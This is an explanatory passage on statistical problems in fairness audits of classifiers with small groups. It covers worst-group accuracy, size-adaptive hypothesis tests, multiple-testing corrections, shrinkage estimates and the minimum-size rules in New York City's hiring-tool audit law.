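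Worst-group accuracy can also hide progress. In a test on toxic comments in six languages, accuracy was lowest for Amharic. One prompt raised it by 6.1 points, a significant gain. But accuracy for German fell slightly and became the lowest, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. A developer can make such gains visible by also reporting the change in accuracy for the group that was worst at the start.

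With many groups, worst-group accuracy may become a poor guide for choosing a model. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) built image collections by redrawing photographs in different artistic styles. Combining K subjects with K styles gives K² groups, up to 144 in the experiments. In the training data, each subject appears mostly in one style, and the other combinations keep only 5 to 20 per cent of their images. As K grew, worst-group accuracy on several collections fell almost to zero while overall accuracy stayed relatively high, and the training methods became hard to tell apart.

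Mussard and colleagues tried choosing a model's settings by the average accuracy of the three worst groups. On a collection of textures, with 50 runs per configuration, this gave better worst-group test accuracy than choosing by the single worst group when K was 4 or more. At K = 8, however, choosing by overall accuracy also did slightly better than choosing by the single worst group. In Marchenko and Somov's experiments, averages over the weakest groups gave more repeatable results, but mainly because they ranked prompts almost as the overall average did. The extra stability may come from giving less weight to the worst group.

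Mussard and colleagues also found that, with 12 subjects and 12 styles, no method that trained without group labels was significantly better than ordinary training on any of eight collections. They suggest that a greater variety of groups reduces bias by itself. That may be true, but a very noisy measure would also make the methods look alike.

### Tests that take group size into account

Many audits compare a group's rate with everyone else's and report a problem if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, such as ten percentage points. The same threshold applies whether the group has ten people or ten thousand. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the threshold with a statistical test.

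If both the group and the rest of the sample contain at least 30 people with each prediction, the test uses the normal approximation. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior distribution in which all rates are equally plausible and updates it with the observed counts. The test then reports a disparity if the central 95 per cent of the resulting distribution for the difference excludes zero.

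Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small for any result to count as evidence. If a model rejects 90 per cent of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the test can detect that the model disadvantages it. If the model rejects 30 per cent, six rejections in a group of ten are enough.

The choice of prior matters most for the smallest groups. Suppose the lender applies the test to its classifier's errors, and the classifier is wrong about 8.2 per cent of everyone else. If a group has one member and the classifier is wrong about that person, the 95 per cent range for the group's error starts at 15.8 per cent, so the test reports a disparity. But if the group's true error were also 8.2 per cent, the test would wrongly report a disparity 8.2 per cent of the time, which is too often for a test at the 5 per cent level. A prior that made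 high error rates unlikely would avoid this false alarm, but the test would then miss more real disparities.

Auditors who test many groups also need to correct for the number of tests. If no real differences exist, 30 independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one false difference. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is software for auditing medical imaging models that applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With 30 groups, the smallest p-value must then be no more than 0.05/30, or about 0.17 per cent, before the auditor can report that result as significant.

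The correction makes real problems much harder to detect. Suppose again that the groups are of 50, and that the auditor knows the normal error is 10 per cent. A group needs 10 mistakes to be reported as having a high error without the correction, while the most extreme group needs 14 with it. A group whose true error is 20 per cent has a 56 per cent chance of reaching 10 mistakes but only an 11 per cent chance of reaching 14.

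A test also gives only a yes-or-no result. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) instead proposes a score called the "significant excess", which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval for the difference between a group's error and everyone else's, or zero if the interval contains zero. The lender's error on group C is 26.8 points above its error on everyone else, with an interval from 20.2 to 33.4, so the significant excess is 20.2 points. A group of 20 with seven mistakes has the same 35 per cent error as group C, but its significant excess is only about 10 points.

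The paper also uses the idea in training, with a penalty that acts mainly on differences too large to be noise. It was tested on 500 German borrowers in 32 groups of about 16. Almost none of the differences between groups were statistically significant, and the model had a log loss of 0.53, about the same as one trained without a penalty. Without the significance threshold, a strong penalty raised the log loss to 0.69, the same as giving every borrower a 50 per cent chance of repaying. That penalty made the model's predictions useless in order to remove differences that may have been due to chance.

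However, the paper acknowledges that the method does nothing to reduce a real disparity in a small group if the group's data cannot establish it. The score also gives developers an incentive to test the model on fewer people, because this widens the intervals and so lowers the score, which counts as an improvement.

### Pulling estimates towards the average

Shrinkage improves a noisy estimate by moving it towards the average of all groups. The estimate for a group becomes

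w · (the group's observed error) + (1 − w) · (the average error), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here s² is the sampling variance of the group's observed error, and τ² is the variance of the true errors across groups. Suppose the average error is 10 per cent and the true errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. For a group of 50, w is about 0.58, so an observed error of 20 per cent becomes an estimate of 15.8 per cent. For a group of 5,000, w is 0.99, so the estimate stays close to the observed error. In groups of 50, this weighting reduces the typical distance between the estimate and the true error from 4.2 to 3.2 points.

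Herlihy and colleagues replace the single average with a regression on the attributes that define the groups. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 then draws on results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. The regression also has a term for each exact combination of attributes, so a group with enough data can keep its own rate. A penalty on the terms determines how much evidence that takes. In experiments on two public data sets and several partly artificial ones, the regression was considerably more accurate than estimating each group's rate separately, especially for small groups. It could also outperform older shrinkage methods such as the James–Stein estimator.

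Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average across groups, but it biases the estimates for individual groups, especially those that differ most from the rest. In the example, a group of 50 with a true error of 35 per cent would receive an average estimate of 24.5 per cent. This bias is acceptable when estimating the typical group's error, but it is dangerous for a worst-group guarantee because it can understate the worst group's error. The regression has the same weakness as pooled training data, since both rely on similarities between groups that a sample of only a few members is too small to confirm.

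### Minimum-size rules in New York City

Auditors can also ignore groups below a certain size. Sutariya and Petersen's software lets users set this minimum, and New York City's rules for auditing automated hiring tools include one.

Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers to use such a tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) specified the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), and the rules took effect in July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The audit measures selection rates, not errors, for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. A category's "impact ratio" is its selection rate divided by that of the category with the highest rate. For a tool that gives scores, the share of people who score above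 the median replaces the selection rate.

Auditors may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. They must justify the omission and still publish the category's number of applicants and rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio. DCWP illustrates the rules with two invented audits. The table compares a category from each audit with a third category, at a very large employer that selects 45 per cent of that category's members.

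| Applicants in the audit | 2 per cent limit | Members of the category | 95% interval for its rate | May the auditor omit its ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 168 | 3.4 | 4 | 30% to 95% | no |
| 2,571 | 51.4 | 17 | 22% to 64% | yes |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 43% to 47% | yes |

Like fairness criteria that weight groups by mass, the rule depends on a group's share of the data instead of its number of members. The small employer therefore has to publish a ratio for four Pacific Islander men, although one different score would change their rate by 25 points, while the very large employer may omit a category whose rate is known to within about 2 points.

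In the audit with 2,571 applicants, the group of 17 is Native American or Alaska Native women, and the tool selected seven of them. Their impact ratio of 0.79 is the only one among the combined categories below 0.8, the usual warning level under a federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline. An auditor who used the exemption would remove the only warning from that table. But if the tool had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90.

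Small audits produce many such warnings by chance, because the impact ratio compares every category with the highest observed rate. The audit with 168 applicants has 14 combined categories of 4 to 20 people. If each had a true rate of 50 per cent, the highest observed rate would be at least 75 per cent about four times out of five. A category with an observed rate of 50 per cent would then have a ratio of 0.67 or less.

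An employer with too little data for a "statistically significant" audit may use test data instead, or combine its records with those of other employers. The rules do not define "statistically significant". Combining records makes the groups larger, but the audit then measures how the tool works across several employers, and the tool may work differently at any one of them.

### Whether to leave small groups out

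The best argument for leaving small groups out is that false alarms can do harm. Lum and colleagues point out that a developer who mistakes noise for a real disparity may retrain the model under fairness constraints and make it less accurate for every group. Testing fewer groups also requires a milder correction for multiple testing, which makes real problems in the remaining groups easier to detect.

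But the groups that auditors leave out for being too small are often those with the most reason to worry about how a model treats them. Lum and colleagues warn that excluding them can marginalise them further. Herlihy and colleagues add that the common alternative, merging small groups into a category such as "other", combines people who may have little in common. A minimum group size also weakens the incentive to collect more data on minorities, an incentive that Woodworth and colleagues saw as a benefit of conditional criteria. A developer may find it easier to keep a group below the minimum, or to divide it into categories that are below it.

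Most arguments for excluding small groups are about rankings and warnings, and an auditor can leave the groups out of those while keeping them in the report. The report only needs to give each group's size, error and interval, and state that the results for the smallest groups support no conclusion. The size limit should be a number of people, or of relevant outcomes such as deaths, rather than a percentage.

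A worst-group guarantee must hold for every group it covers. If one of those groups has ten people in the test set, the guaranteed maximum error cannot be below about 28 per cent, even if the classifier was right about all ten.
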